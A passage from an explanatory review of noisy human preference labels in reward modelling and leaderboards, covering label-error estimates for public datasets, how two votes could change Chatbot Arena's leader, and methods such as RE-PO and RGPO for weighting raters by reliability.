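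Experiments with patterned errors are rarer, and their results are less reassuring. In *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), the chance that a label was flipped depended on features of the answers. Direct preference optimization and a variant called SimPO quickly got worse as the share of flipped labels grew, while methods designed for noisy labels held up better. The training method also mattered in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), where simulated raters made most of their mistakes on close pairs. As error rates rose from 5% to 38%, Bradley-Terry reward models lost more performance than models trained as ordinary classifiers.

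Discarding labels can also help when the errors follow a pattern. When errors were concentrated on close pairs, Gao and colleagues improved their model by keeping only clear preferences, although this removed more than half the data. When labels were flipped at random, the same filter didn't help, because it removed right and wrong labels in equal proportion. To identify the clear preferences, they used the model that defined the correct answers, which real developers don't have. OpenAI had to rely on raters' stated confidence and agreement rates, and its filters didn't help.

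It remains unclear which pairs matter most. In *Aligning to Illusions*, flipping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while flipping the clearest 30% left it largely intact. This is surprising, because a wrong label on an easy pair should move the scores more than one on a close pair. It also fits poorly with *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), which sorted a dataset by estimated strength of preference and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the weakest fifth did worse than chance, those trained on the next fifth did about as well as chance, and only those trained on the remaining 60% learned much. If models learn so little from close pairs, flipping those pairs should do little damage.

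*Secrets of RLHF* calls the weakest fifth of the data "incorrect". The strength estimates came from reward models trained on the same dataset, so a label counts as incorrect when it contradicts the labels on similar pairs. A fact-checker's label against a response with an invented source would therefore count as incorrect, even though it is right.

### Noise estimates for public datasets

How far these experiments apply to real data depends on how noisy that data is, and published estimates vary widely. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran five public datasets through Cleanlab, a program that flags labels a trained classifier rates as unlikely.

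| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labels flagged as possible errors |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data) | People | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 47.8% |

The last figure is too high to be a rate of random errors. It would make the labels in SHP, a collection of preferences inferred from Reddit votes, barely more accurate than coin flips. Even a perfect judge could match only about 52% of the labels if 47.8% were random errors, but a reward model in a table compiled by Gao and colleagues matched about 74%. Similarly, AI judges in the table matched at least 70% of Anthropic's labels, when the limit would be 61% if 39% of them were random errors. Errors could be that common only if they followed patterns that a model can learn to predict.

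The format of the data may explain much of the gap between datasets. Pan and colleagues counted 321,600 items in Anthropic's dataset, twice its number of pairs, which suggests they treated each answer separately as good or bad. A poor answer then counts as good if it was chosen over a worse one, and a good answer counts as bad if the rater preferred a better one. The classifier will mark many such labels as implausible even when the rater chose correctly. HelpSteer's raters scored each answer separately, on a scale of 0 to 4, so its labels suit this treatment much better.

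A low estimate doesn't prove quality either, because a classifier can learn consistent mistakes and then fail to flag them. *Aligning to Illusions* reports that correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. People found the bug by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

Simpler estimates count any difference from a reference label as noise. Gao and colleagues estimate that noise is typically 20–40%, partly because crowdworkers on one benchmark differed from the reference labels 19–37% of the time. This method conflates disagreement with error. Two raters who are each 84% accurate disagree on 27% of pairs, and when raters disagree because their tastes differ, neither is necessarily wrong.

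Reward model scores tend not to reflect this distinction. *Diverging Preferences* reports that reward models predict about as large a score gap between two responses when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when trained on every rater's label. A program that uses these confident predictions to find label errors can therefore flag the two dissenting labels in a 3–2 split, whether those raters were careless, had different tastes or were the only ones who had checked the facts.

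## How few votes can decide a model leaderboard

Recalculating a leaderboard takes far less computing power than retraining a reward model, so researchers can search directly for the votes that decide it. Huang, Shen and colleagues searched nine rankings, including Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), for a very small set of votes whose removal would put a different model in first place.

### Finding the decisive votes

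Testing every possible set of votes is infeasible. The Chatbot Arena dataset had 57,477 votes, so testing even every pair would mean recomputing the ranking about 1.65 billion times. There are more than 10¹⁹⁴ possible sets of 57 votes (0.1% of the total), according to MIT News' *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable*.

The researchers used a shortcut from *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), which Tamara Broderick, who worked on both papers, wrote with Ryan Giordano and Rachael Meager. It starts from the ranking based on all the votes and estimates how much the gap between two models' scores would change if a given vote counted slightly less. This estimate is called an influence function. The method then removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead and recomputes the scores.

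A toy ranking shows which votes those tend to be. Models X and Y have never been compared directly, but each has played 100 matches against a weaker model, Z. X won 91 and Y won 90. In the Bradley-Terry model, each one's score relative to Z is the natural logarithm of its win-loss ratio, which is 2.314 for X and 2.197 for Y, so X leads by 0.116.

For a model with n matches and a predicted chance p of winning each one, a single vote contributes approximately

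(y − p) / (n × p × (1 − p))

to its score, where y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Each of Y's wins adds 0.011 and each of its losses subtracts 0.1. Dropping two of Y's losses should therefore raise its score by about 0.2, enough to overtake X. Recomputing confirms this: with 90 wins and 8 losses, Y scores 2.420 and leads by 0.107. Reversing the order by dropping X's wins instead would take 11 votes. Upsets have far more influence than expected results, just as wrong labels on easy pairs do in reward-model training.

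On a real leaderboard, each vote also affects models that were not in the match, so the calculation uses a matrix in place of the simple denominator. Huang and colleagues compared the leader with its rivals, starting with the closest. Checking about 50,000 votes took under three minutes on a personal computer. They recomputed the ranking each time, so every change they report is real. But the method can miss smaller sets of votes, since several votes may have more effect together than their separate estimates suggest.

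### Two votes out of 57,477

Removing two votes changed the leader on Chatbot Arena. The other rankings were more robust, but removing well under 1% of the results was still enough to change most of them.

| Ranking | Decided by | Results in total | Results removed to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | Games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
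| Chatbot Arena | AI judge | 49,938 | 9 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | AI judge | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | Matches | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | Expert raters | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

The exact numbers depend on how the researchers treat ties. In an earlier version of the analysis, which left ties out, 9 of 39,716 votes were enough to decide the leaderboard on Chatbot Arena, and 83 of 2,575 were enough on MT-bench, a set of handcrafted test questions.

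GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model in both decisive Chatbot Arena votes. The paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-4-0125-preview or GPT-4-1106-preview originally ranked first. But dropping a model's losses can only help it, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have been second and moved up to first when those two votes were dropped.

One visitor had asked how to write Python classes that others could install, and preferred the answer from Vicuna-13b, which breaks off mid-word. The other wanted challenging C++ projects for a student's CV, and preferred a list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Most of the ideas on that list were AI applications not particularly linked to C++. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which favoured GPT-4's answer each time, rating the pairs 4.5 and 5 on a scale where 5 meant that one answer was clearly better. GPT-5.1 is not an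 ideal judge, because OpenAI made both it and GPT-4, and GPT-4's answer was shown first both times. Still, the unfinished answer is hard to defend. Broderick told MIT News that such voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or honestly not known which answer was better.

The method ignores what the answers contain. It picked these votes because a much lower-ranked model won, and a search for upsets will turn up mistakes. Other upsets might have worked equally well. Decisive votes lower in the ranking could be ordinary. One vote, in which tenth-placed Gemini Pro beat eleventh-placed Mixtral, was enough to change which models made the top ten. Models this evenly matched should each win about half the time, so there is no reason to think that voter was careless.

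### How close the race was

Huang and colleagues also removed votes at random, repeating each test 100 times. When they removed 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, the leader kept first place in 77 trials. When they removed 0.1%, it kept first place in 97. In the other eight rankings, the leader kept first place in every trial that removed 1% of the votes.

These rates show how small the lead was. Dropping 1% of votes at random typically moves the gap between two models' scores by about a tenth of its standard error, the usual measure of chance variation. A shift of that size would change the leader in 23% of trials only if the lead was about 0.07 standard errors. The 0.1% test gives a similar figure, 0.06. Statisticians usually want a lead of about two standard errors before taking it seriously, so the two GPT-4 versions were effectively tied.

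Arena's ranking method allows for this by letting models share a rank when their confidence intervals overlap. Under that method, changing the group of models in first place took 29 votes on Chatbot Arena and 160 on Webdev Arena. The ranking is still sensitive, but 29 votes is a better measure than two of how easily someone could change a result that Arena would treat as meaningful.

Changing the leader takes more votes when the gap between it and its rivals is larger. When the researchers removed all matches involving GPT-4-1106-preview, it took 38 votes to change the leader. When they also removed the other close rivals in the top five, it took 63.

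### Why more votes need not help

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* shows why this fragility can persist as votes accumulate, even if the statistical model is exactly right. The share of the data that must be removed to overturn a lead depends on the size of the lead relative to how much individual results vary. More data makes the estimates of both quantities more precise but doesn't change the quantities themselves.

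The toy ranking illustrates this if X keeps winning 91% of its matches against Z and Y keeps winning 90%:

| Total matches | X's lead in standard errors | Matches removed to put Y ahead | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.24 | 2 | 1% |
| 2,000 | 0.76 | 11 | 0.55% |
| 20,000 | 2.4 | 110 | 0.55% |
| 200,000 | 7.6 | 1,099 | 0.55% |

With 200,000 matches, X's lead can't reasonably be attributed to chance, yet removing about one match in 180 still reverses it if the removed matches are all Y's losses. Random errors cancel as matches accumulate, but the effects of these removals add up because each one helps Y.

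However, the number of votes in that set grows from 2 to 1,099. One casual visitor could have cast the 2 votes, but 1,099 would take a great many people or one extraordinarily busy person. More votes therefore keep a ranking from depending on any one ordinary voter, even when they don't improve the percentage.

### Why MT-bench was sturdier

The MT-bench result is the most favourable to careful raters. The benchmark's 58 raters were mostly graduate students, and changing the top-ranked model took 2.7% of their votes, nearly 800 times the share needed on Chatbot Arena. Huang and colleagues think the expert raters and carefully constructed questions probably explain the difference.

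Their own results suggest that expertise is not the main reason. With AI judges in place of people, changing the ranking still took 1.7% of the votes on MT-bench and 0.018% on Chatbot Arena, a more than 90-fold difference that human expertise can't explain. Sports results involve no raters, but the NBA ranking was almost as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, and the tennis ranking was nearly as sturdy as MT-bench's.

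Larger gaps between models are a more convincing explanation. Chatbot Arena's top two were versions of the same model, while MT-bench's were GPT-4 and Claude-v1, from different companies. In the earlier analysis without ties, MT-bench's leader won 63% of its direct matches against the runner-up, compared with 55% on Chatbot Arena. But with an AI judge, MT-bench's leader won only 52% of those matches, and changing the leader still took 27 of 2,180 votes. Direct matches are an imperfect measure of the gap because a Bradley-Terry score also depends on matches against other models.

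The percentages also exaggerate the contrast. Because Chatbot Arena divided its votes among at least 45 models, many of the votes had little effect on the top two. Adding thousands of matches between weak models would reduce the share of votes that decides first place without making first place any less secure.

Question design may help too. In November 2025, Arena introduced a separate leaderboard based on the 5.5% of prompts that it classed as expert-level, and reported that these prompts distinguished models more sharply. Arena selected prompts rather than voters, but people who ask expert questions are probably also better at judging the answers, so the result doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the voters. A better test would have experts and ordinary visitors judge the same answers to the same prompts.

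Each rater also contributed a far larger share of the votes in MT-bench, averaging 58 votes, or 1.7% of the total. Two average raters together cast more than the 92 decisive votes, though one person's votes would rarely all push the ranking in the same direction.

### From votes to voters

Huang and colleagues chose votes for their effect, without regard to who cast them, so their result doesn't show that the ranking depends on a few people. Removing a real voter removes both the wins and the losses that person's votes gave to models, so most of the effects tend to cancel.

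The random-removal test gives a better idea of one person's importance. Someone who had cast 57 typical votes would have had about a 3% chance of deciding which model led. With enough voters that active, several could each have decided the leader, regardless of how careful they were. A person with a consistent taste, such as always preferring long answers, could have a larger effect than the same number of random votes.

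Whether such voters exist depends on how unevenly people vote, and little data on this is available. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's original paper, reports about 240,000 votes from over 90,000 users by January 2024. The average was below three votes per user, but a few users could still have cast hundreds.

*3D Arena* (2025) reports more detailed figures for a similar site, which covers AI-generated 3D objects. The site received 123,243 votes from 8,096 users, with a median of 8 votes per user and a mean of 15.2. About 62% of users cast 1–10 votes, 35% cast 11–50, and 3.7% cast more than 50. The paper presents this as evidence against a few "super voters". But given these figures, the busiest 3.7%, about 300 people, could have cast anywhere from 12% to 66% of all votes, and at the upper end voting would be highly concentrated.

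Outsiders may not be able to check this for Arena. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena invites anyone to audit the leaderboard using the portion of its data that it releases. The Arena FAQ describes that data as prompts, outcomes and model pairings, and mentions no voter identifiers. With those fields alone, an auditor can find influential votes but can't tell whether the same person cast them.

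Arena does filter its votes. Since July 2025, it has limited how many votes count from the most frequently repeated prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes. It also discards conversations in which a user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4%. In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings barely changed. It has other defences against abuse, including bot protection and rate limiting, according to *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*.

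Since May 2026, Arena has also counted votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons between two models. It found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, so it added a term to the Bradley-Terry model to correct for their average bias. The changelog lists no similar correction for individual voters.

None of these measures is well suited to catching two isolated mistakes. Arena's filter for anomalous voters relies on patterns, and two votes barely form one. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) found that votes from apathetic users are hard to detect afterwards, and that a dataset with 10% random votes can shift a model's rank by up to five places. The filter may do more good against careless people who vote often, because they make more errors and their errors are easier to recognise.

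### Influence functions for reward models

*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) also applied influence functions to reward models, estimating how individual training labels affect a model's performance. In its experiments, the estimates revealed biases among labellers and helped guide non-experts towards experts' judgments. Adding up the estimates for each rater's labels would give a first indication of which raters affect the model most.

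Such estimates are harder to verify than those for a leaderboard, because each check requires retraining the model. They also depend on who labelled the test pairs. If those raters preferred fluent but false answers, the method would mark a fact-checker's labels as harmful.

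## Finding careful raters and weighting their labels

To get more from careful raters, a developer has to identify them and then decide how much more weight to give their labels. The usual ways of checking workers work poorly for preference labels, and a rater can seem skilled after scoring well on a short test by luck.

### Ways to check a rater

| Method | What it measures | Main cost | What it misses |
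|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | Performance on a trial task before hiring | Paid trial work and someone to mark it | Carelessness that starts after hiring |
| Gold questions | Accuracy on pairs with a clear answer | Writing, verifying and replacing the questions | Judgment on close or subjective pairs |
| Agreement with researchers | Similarity to the researchers' choices | Researchers' time | Researchers' own mistakes and tastes |
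| Agreement with peers | Similarity to other raters' choices | Extra labels on the same pairs | Mistakes that most raters share |
| Repeated items | Stability of a rater's own choices | Extra labels from the same rater | Mistakes the rater makes every time |
| Time spent | Speed | Almost nothing | What the rater did with the time |

Screening has a weak record of finding careful raters, since InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with each other no more often than an unscreened group did. People also try harder when they know they are being screened.

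Gold questions can still be used to check raters after hiring, but each needs a clear correct answer, and most questions that have one are easy. A rater who reads both responses but never checks a fact will pass an easy gold question as reliably as one who checks everything. Pairing a fluent false response with a plain correct one would distinguish these two raters, but someone has to verify the facts in each pair and replace the pair once raters start to recognise it.

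Completion time is the easiest signal to collect but the hardest to interpret, because a rater may choose quickly out of carelessness or because the pair is easy. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using it only to decide whose work to review, and avoiding pay schemes that penalize slow, deliberate work.

They also recommend that 5% to 8% of a rater's items be repeats, with at least 20 other items between the two showings and at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. In their example, five raters label 2,000 items each at $0.50 a label. Repeating 5% of the items gives 100 repeats per rater and adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. With only 20 repeats, a rater who is consistent 75% of the time has a standard error of about ten percentage points, which is small enough to spot someone choosing at random but too large to rank the others.

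### Why other people are a poor yardstick for preferences

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares expert checks with repeated items. In its model, a rater judges a fraction of the pairs carefully and picks an answer at random on the rest. A careful rater can still disagree with the majority. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a careful rater chosen at random has a 30% chance of preferring B.

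This makes a careful rater hard to recognise from outside. Write u for the share of people who prefer A, and e for the probability that the expert prefers A. Then

agreement with the expert = ½ + 2c(u − ½)(e − ½)

If u and e are both 70%, a fully careful rater agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and a rater who tosses a coin on every pair agrees 50%. Comparing raters with one another has the same problem. The developer also can't judge a rater by the finished model, because its training mixes many people's labels and the results arrive late.

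Repeated items compare raters with themselves, so differences in taste drop out. If a careful rater changes their answer with probability d, then

agreement with oneself = ½ + c(½ − d)

The table applies these formulas to two raters, one careful on every pair and one careful on 80%. The last column gives the number of checked items needed to tell them apart with a 5% risk of each kind of mistake.

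| Check | Agreement, fully careful | Agreement, 80% careful | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, opinion split 70–30 | 58% | 56.4% | About 10,300 |
| Expert, opinion split 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | About 190 |
| Repeats, careful raters change 5% of answers | 95% | 86% | About 110 |
| Repeats, careful raters change 32% of answers | 68% | 64.4% | About 1,900 |

Liu and colleagues estimated how divided opinion is in four real datasets, partly from the predictions of existing reward models. They then calculated the fewest labels per rater that an ideal inspector, who knew the true split on every pair, would have to check. This minimum was roughly 100 to 500 for PKU, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback, and much lower for Skywork, where most pairs have a clear winner. If each rater produces 1,000 labels a week, checking several hundred of them makes little sense, since the experts could do the labelling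 themselves.

Repeated items did better than expert checks in their calculations, especially on PKU, where most pairs are close. But this advantage depends on careful people rarely changing their minds. When the ten people who judged answers from their own ChatGPT histories judged them a second time, they made the same choice only 68% of the time. If they were all careful, d is 32%, as in the last row. Repeated items then do better than expert checks only on pairs where opinion is more evenly split than about 80–20.

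The model's careless raters also all toss coins. A real one who always picks the longer answer would look perfect on repeated items.

### Paying for care

A company can tie pay to these checks by giving a fixed bonus to raters who pass a threshold, such as 85 consistent answers out of 100, or by raising pay in proportion to the number of consistent answers.

Liu and colleagues compared proportional pay and a bonus with an ideal in which the company sees exactly how careful each rater is. The company falls short of that ideal because the results of checks depend partly on luck, so it has to pay risk-averse raters extra to accept the uncertainty. With n checked items, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/n under proportional pay and 1/√(n log n) under a bonus. Raising n from 100 to 400 therefore cuts the shortfall by 75% under proportional pay and by about 56% under a bonus. No contract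 can make the shortfall shrink at a faster rate than 1/n.

Earlier theory favoured bonuses, but it assumed that workers choose among a few fixed levels of effort. When effort can vary continuously, a rater offered a bonus aims just far enough above the threshold to be fairly safe, and sometimes still misses it. If raters are indifferent to risk, proportional pay reaches the ideal with any number of checks.

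These results come from proofs and simulations, not from trials with paid raters. Anyone running such a trial would need to watch for raters who learn how to game the check. If pay depends on choosing consistently on repeated items, a rater can earn the maximum by always picking the longer response, without reading either one.

### Traits do not reveal consistent raters

Picking consistent people by questionnaire would be cheaper. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with the 0-to-100 harm scores in PluriHarms. For 97 people, they tried to predict how much a person's scores vary within a theme from age, sex, race, education, income, politics, religion, social media use, experience of toxic content and three psychological factors. None of these was a useful predictor, and including them barely reduced the unexplained differences between people. The researchers report the same pattern in PRISM.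 Small effects remain possible, but they would be too small to guide hiring.

Raters can still differ in lasting ways that a questionnaire fails to capture. In the PluriHarms model, once differences between themes are set aside, lasting differences between people make up about 24% of the remaining variance, so a person's consistency in one theme is a poor guide to their consistency in another. If the measure is averaged over the 23 or so themes available per person, lasting differences would account for up to 88% of the variance, though this is too optimistic because the themes share prompts. A developer may therefore be able to find consistent raters by watching a lot of their work. It is less certain that these raters are also careful, because the measure penalises people who draw sharp distinctions within a theme.

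### How chance creates apparent stars

Suppose 40 raters all truly agree with reference labels 73% of the time, and a developer scores each of them on 50 pairs. The team size and agreement rate are roughly InstructGPT's. Each score has a standard error of √(0.73 × 0.27 / 50), or 6.3 points. The highest of 40 such scores is typically about 2.2 standard errors above the average, so by chance alone the best rater will appear to agree about 87% of the time and the worst about 59%. The top four will average about 84%.

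Weighting the labels makes the mistake worse. If the developer treats the scores as accuracies and uses the log-odds weights from crowdsourcing theory, the highest-scoring rater gets a weight of 1.90 and the lowest-scoring rater gets 0.36. The first rater's vote then counts about five times as much as the second's, even though the two are equally good.

The spread of the scores gives a first indication of whether the raters really differ. If 40 raters were identical, the standard deviation of their scores would usually be between about 5 and 8 points by chance, so a developer who observes 6 points has little reason to rank them.

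If the spread is larger, shrinkage corrects for luck by pulling each score towards the average:

adjusted score = average + k × (score − average)

Here k is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, the variance is 64. Chance accounts for about 39 of that, leaving 25, so k is 25/64, or about 0.39. The score of 87% then becomes 78%, and the score of 59% becomes 68%. With 500 pairs per rater, chance would add only about 4 to the variance, k would rise to about 0.86, and the scores would need little adjustment.

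A developer can check more directly by picking the top raters on one set of pairs and scoring them again on another. If all 40 raters are equally good, the top scorer's expected score on the new set is 73%. Only the second score is a fair estimate, because the developer used the first to pick that person. Likewise, a developer who fires the five lowest scorers after one short test may be firing five typical raters.

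### RE-PO: weighting labels during training

A simple way to allow for unreliable raters is to add one number per rater to the Bradley-Terry model. Crowd-BT, a ranking method from 2013, does this with a reliability r, the probability that a rater's label matches the true preference:

P(rater prefers A to B) = r × P(A is better) + (1 − r) × P(B is better)

When r is 1, this is the ordinary model. When r is ½, the rater's labels carry no information. Crowd-BT estimates the reliabilities together with the scores of the items. *RE-PO* applies the same idea to a chat model, which supplies the probability that A is better. Training proceeds in small batches of labels:

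1. Give every rater a starting reliability, 0.9 in the main experiments.
2. For each label, take m, the probability that the chat model currently assigns to the labelled preference. The probability that the label is correct is then w = mr / (mr + (1 − m)(1 − r)).
3. Update the chat model, counting the label with weight w and its reverse with weight 1 − w.
4. Move each rater's reliability a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in the batch, then go on to the next batch.

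The table shows how much one new label changes the scores on the easy pair from the opening section, where the model already scores A two points higher than B.

| Label | Ordinary training | *RE-PO*, rater reliability 0.9 | *RE-PO*, rater reliability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For A, the model's favourite | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| For B | 0.88 | 0.43 | 0.05 |

*RE-PO* roughly halves the effect of a surprising label from a trusted rater and nearly removes it for a doubtful rater. When w is recalculated for every batch, the formula moves the scores by w − m, which is positive whenever r is above ½. A suspect label then still moves the model towards the answer the rater chose, only much less, although the paper describes a low w as turning training towards the opposite answer.

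The largest reported gains come from data without rater identifiers. The researchers trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts and treated all the labels as if one rater had produced them. They used AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with reference answers, to compare *RE-PO* with the ordinary versions of four methods that train directly on pairs: DPO (direct preference optimization), IPO, SimPO and CPO. *RE-PO* scored higher in all 16 comparisons, by up to seven points. For Mistral with DPO, the win rate adjusted for answer length rose from 28.5% to 35.5%.

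With only one virtual rater, the method can't favour careful raters, so the whole gain comes from giving some examples less weight. The gain was seven points when the starting reliability was 0.9, but between 2.4 and 2.9 points when it was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

Some of the discounted labels do look wrong. One prompt asked for a single number classifying a text about a film. The preferred answer gave the right number but then invented further exercises and got several wrong, while the rejected answer gave the right number and a short explanation. *RE-PO* estimated the probability that this label was correct at about 4%.

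The MultiPref test is more relevant to careful raters, because its 227 raters are real people with identifiers. Length-adjusted win rates rose from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral. But the baseline was ordinary DPO, which weights neither raters nor examples. To isolate the value of knowing who labelled what, researchers would need to compare these results with a version that gives all 227 raters the same reliability, or one that shuffles their identifiers.

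*RE-PO* also tests whether its method can recover the known reliabilities of simulated raters. The researchers made copies of UltraFeedback, added random errors to them, and used GPT-4o's labels as the truth. The estimates closely followed the true values for one simulated rater and for two. This shows that the method can detect random errors, but not how well it measures the reliability of people, whose errors follow patterns.

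### A model in place of a second rater

*RE-PO* doesn't need several raters to label the same pair. When each pair has only one label, it uses the chat model's prediction in place of a second rater's label. The model has learned from other raters' labels on similar pairs, as well as from its earlier training. If a rater keeps choosing answers that the model scores lower, their estimated reliability falls.

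The method risks being circular because it uses the model to judge the labels the model trains on. The paper proves that the reliability estimates converge to the true values if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences, but a model that met this condition would have little left to learn. The paper also acknowledges that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

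The fact-checkers from earlier sections show what can go wrong with an ordinary model. Suppose a fifth of the pairs contain a fluent but false answer, and the model gives that answer a 90% chance of being better. On the other pairs, it gives the right answer a 90% chance. Most raters always choose the answer the model rates higher, so their estimated reliability rises to 100%. The fact-checkers reject the false answers, so their estimated reliability settles at 87.5%. On the pairs with false answers, their labels then change the model only 38% as much as in ordinary training, while the other raters' wrong labels keep their full effect.

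A few verified pairs could remove this circularity if the developer uses them to set the reliabilities directly. If they are only added to the training data, the model will also estimate whether their labels are correct.

### RGPO: weighting by consensus

Huang and colleagues presented a different method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). RGPO needs several labels per pair, and most of its processing happens before training.

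RGPO begins with the Dawid-Skene procedure, allowing three verdicts (A, B or a tie). It estimates how often each rater gives each verdict when A is truly better, when B is, and when the answers are equally good. These estimates will show if a rater avoids taking sides by calling too many ties. A rater's reliability is their rate of correct verdicts, averaged over the three cases. RGPO then assigns each pair its most probable verdict and drops the ties.

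The remaining pairs get a weight based on consensus. RGPO ignores votes for a tie, weights the others by reliability, and works out the share of the weighted vote on each side. If these shares are x and 1 − x, then

s = 1 + x log₂ x + (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

weight = ½(1 + tanh(s))

At this stage, the weight depends much more on how far the raters agree than on who they are. An even split gives s = 0 and a weight of 0.5. A unanimous vote gives s = 1 and a weight of 0.88, so it counts about 1.8 times as much. With four equally reliable raters, a 3–1 vote gets a weight of 0.59. If the dissenter has a reliability of 0.8 and the other three 0.6, the weight falls only to 0.55.

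Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, SimPO and IPO, using either RGPO or a verdict that counts all raters equally. They tested the models on AlpacaEval 2 and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts. RGPO scored higher in 32 of 36 comparisons, mostly by one to three points. The largest gains were with SimPO. On MultiPref, for example, RGPO raised Qwen's length-adjusted win rate from 73.1% to 80.1%. However, some of the SimPO gains only made up part of a loss caused by ordinary SimPO. On HelpSteer2, ordinary SimPO cut Llama's unadjusted win rate from 31.6% to 12.3%, and RGPO brought it back to 25.6%.

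The researchers also trained Llama on MultiPref with DPO and one part of RGPO at a time:

| Version | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Equal votes, no weights | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Consensus weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability-based verdicts only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Consensus weights alone achieved almost nothing. Most of the gain came from the new verdicts, which depend on the estimated reliability of real raters. This is the best evidence here that knowing who gave each label can help.

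But the new verdicts also change which pairs the model is trained on. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%, so RGPO trained on about a fifth fewer pairs than the baseline. Dropping contested pairs might have helped regardless of who had labelled them. As a check, the researchers removed labels that raters had marked as unsure or as guesses, which brought smaller gains. That removed only 4% of the labels, though, so the comparison isn't fair. A better one would drop the same number of pairs using an unweighted count of votes.

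HelpSteer2 has no rater identifiers, so RGPO treated each position in the list of labels as a rater. Each of the "six annotators" is a position filled by different people on different pairs, so the HelpSteer2 results can't come from weighting individual people. The positions' estimated reliabilities ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, which the researchers take as a sign of useful differences. One possible explanation for the range is that the later positions exist only for pairs with extra labels, which may be unusual.

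*RE-PO* and RGPO produce different reliability estimates for the same 227 MultiPref raters. *RE-PO* puts its reliable majority near 100%, and even closer when the starting value is higher. RGPO finds a bell-shaped distribution with a mean of 0.65 and most raters between 0.5 and 0.8. The figures aren't directly comparable, since RGPO includes ties and random guessing would score 0.33 on its scale. Neither method finds a small group of excellent raters clearly separated from a careless majority. RGPO does give a few people very low scores, but Huang and colleagues found that these were mainly people with very few labels, whose scores shrinkage would have moved towards the average.

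### HelpSteer2 filters labels, not people

NVIDIA filtered its HelpSteer2 preference data more simply, one pair at a time, without scoring individual raters (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 to +3. They couldn't call a tie but could reject both answers as invalid. NVIDIA averaged the three most similar labels for each pair. It dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three were more than two points apart, and a further 22% whose average rounded to zero.

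Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.489 for the raw labels. It rose to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the last. Much of this increase follows automatically from the filtering. Three labels within two points of each other can have opposite signs only if each is −1 or +1, and then their average rounds to zero. The filter therefore removes every pair for which the three remaining labels favor different answers, and the final kappa reflects only differences in how strongly raters preferred the same answer.

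The 7,118 pairs that remained, combined with the dataset's separate helpfulness ratings, helped train a reward model that topped the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024. But if four people score a pair 2, 2, 3 and −2, the −2 is discarded, whether it came from a careless rater or one who checked the facts. If one person gave many of the discarded labels, that person may be the worst rater on the project or the only one checking sources. A developer who can see who gave each label could find out by verifying a sample of that person's discarded labels, but outsiders can't, because the public data doesn't identify raters.

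## Risks of giving careful raters more weight

A rater's reliability can be closely linked to their opinions, although methods for weighting raters treat the two as separate. In the PluriHarms harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the less consistent half. The correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. A developer who gave more weight to the consistent raters would therefore also get a stricter standard of harm.

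### What the filter removed

The researchers split the raters at the median of the inconsistency ratio described earlier, which is a person's variance within a theme divided by their variance across random prompts. For each prompt, they repeatedly drew five raters from the whole pool, five from the consistent half and five from the inconsistent half. They took the majority verdict of each group of five, with a score of 50 as the cutoff for "harmful".

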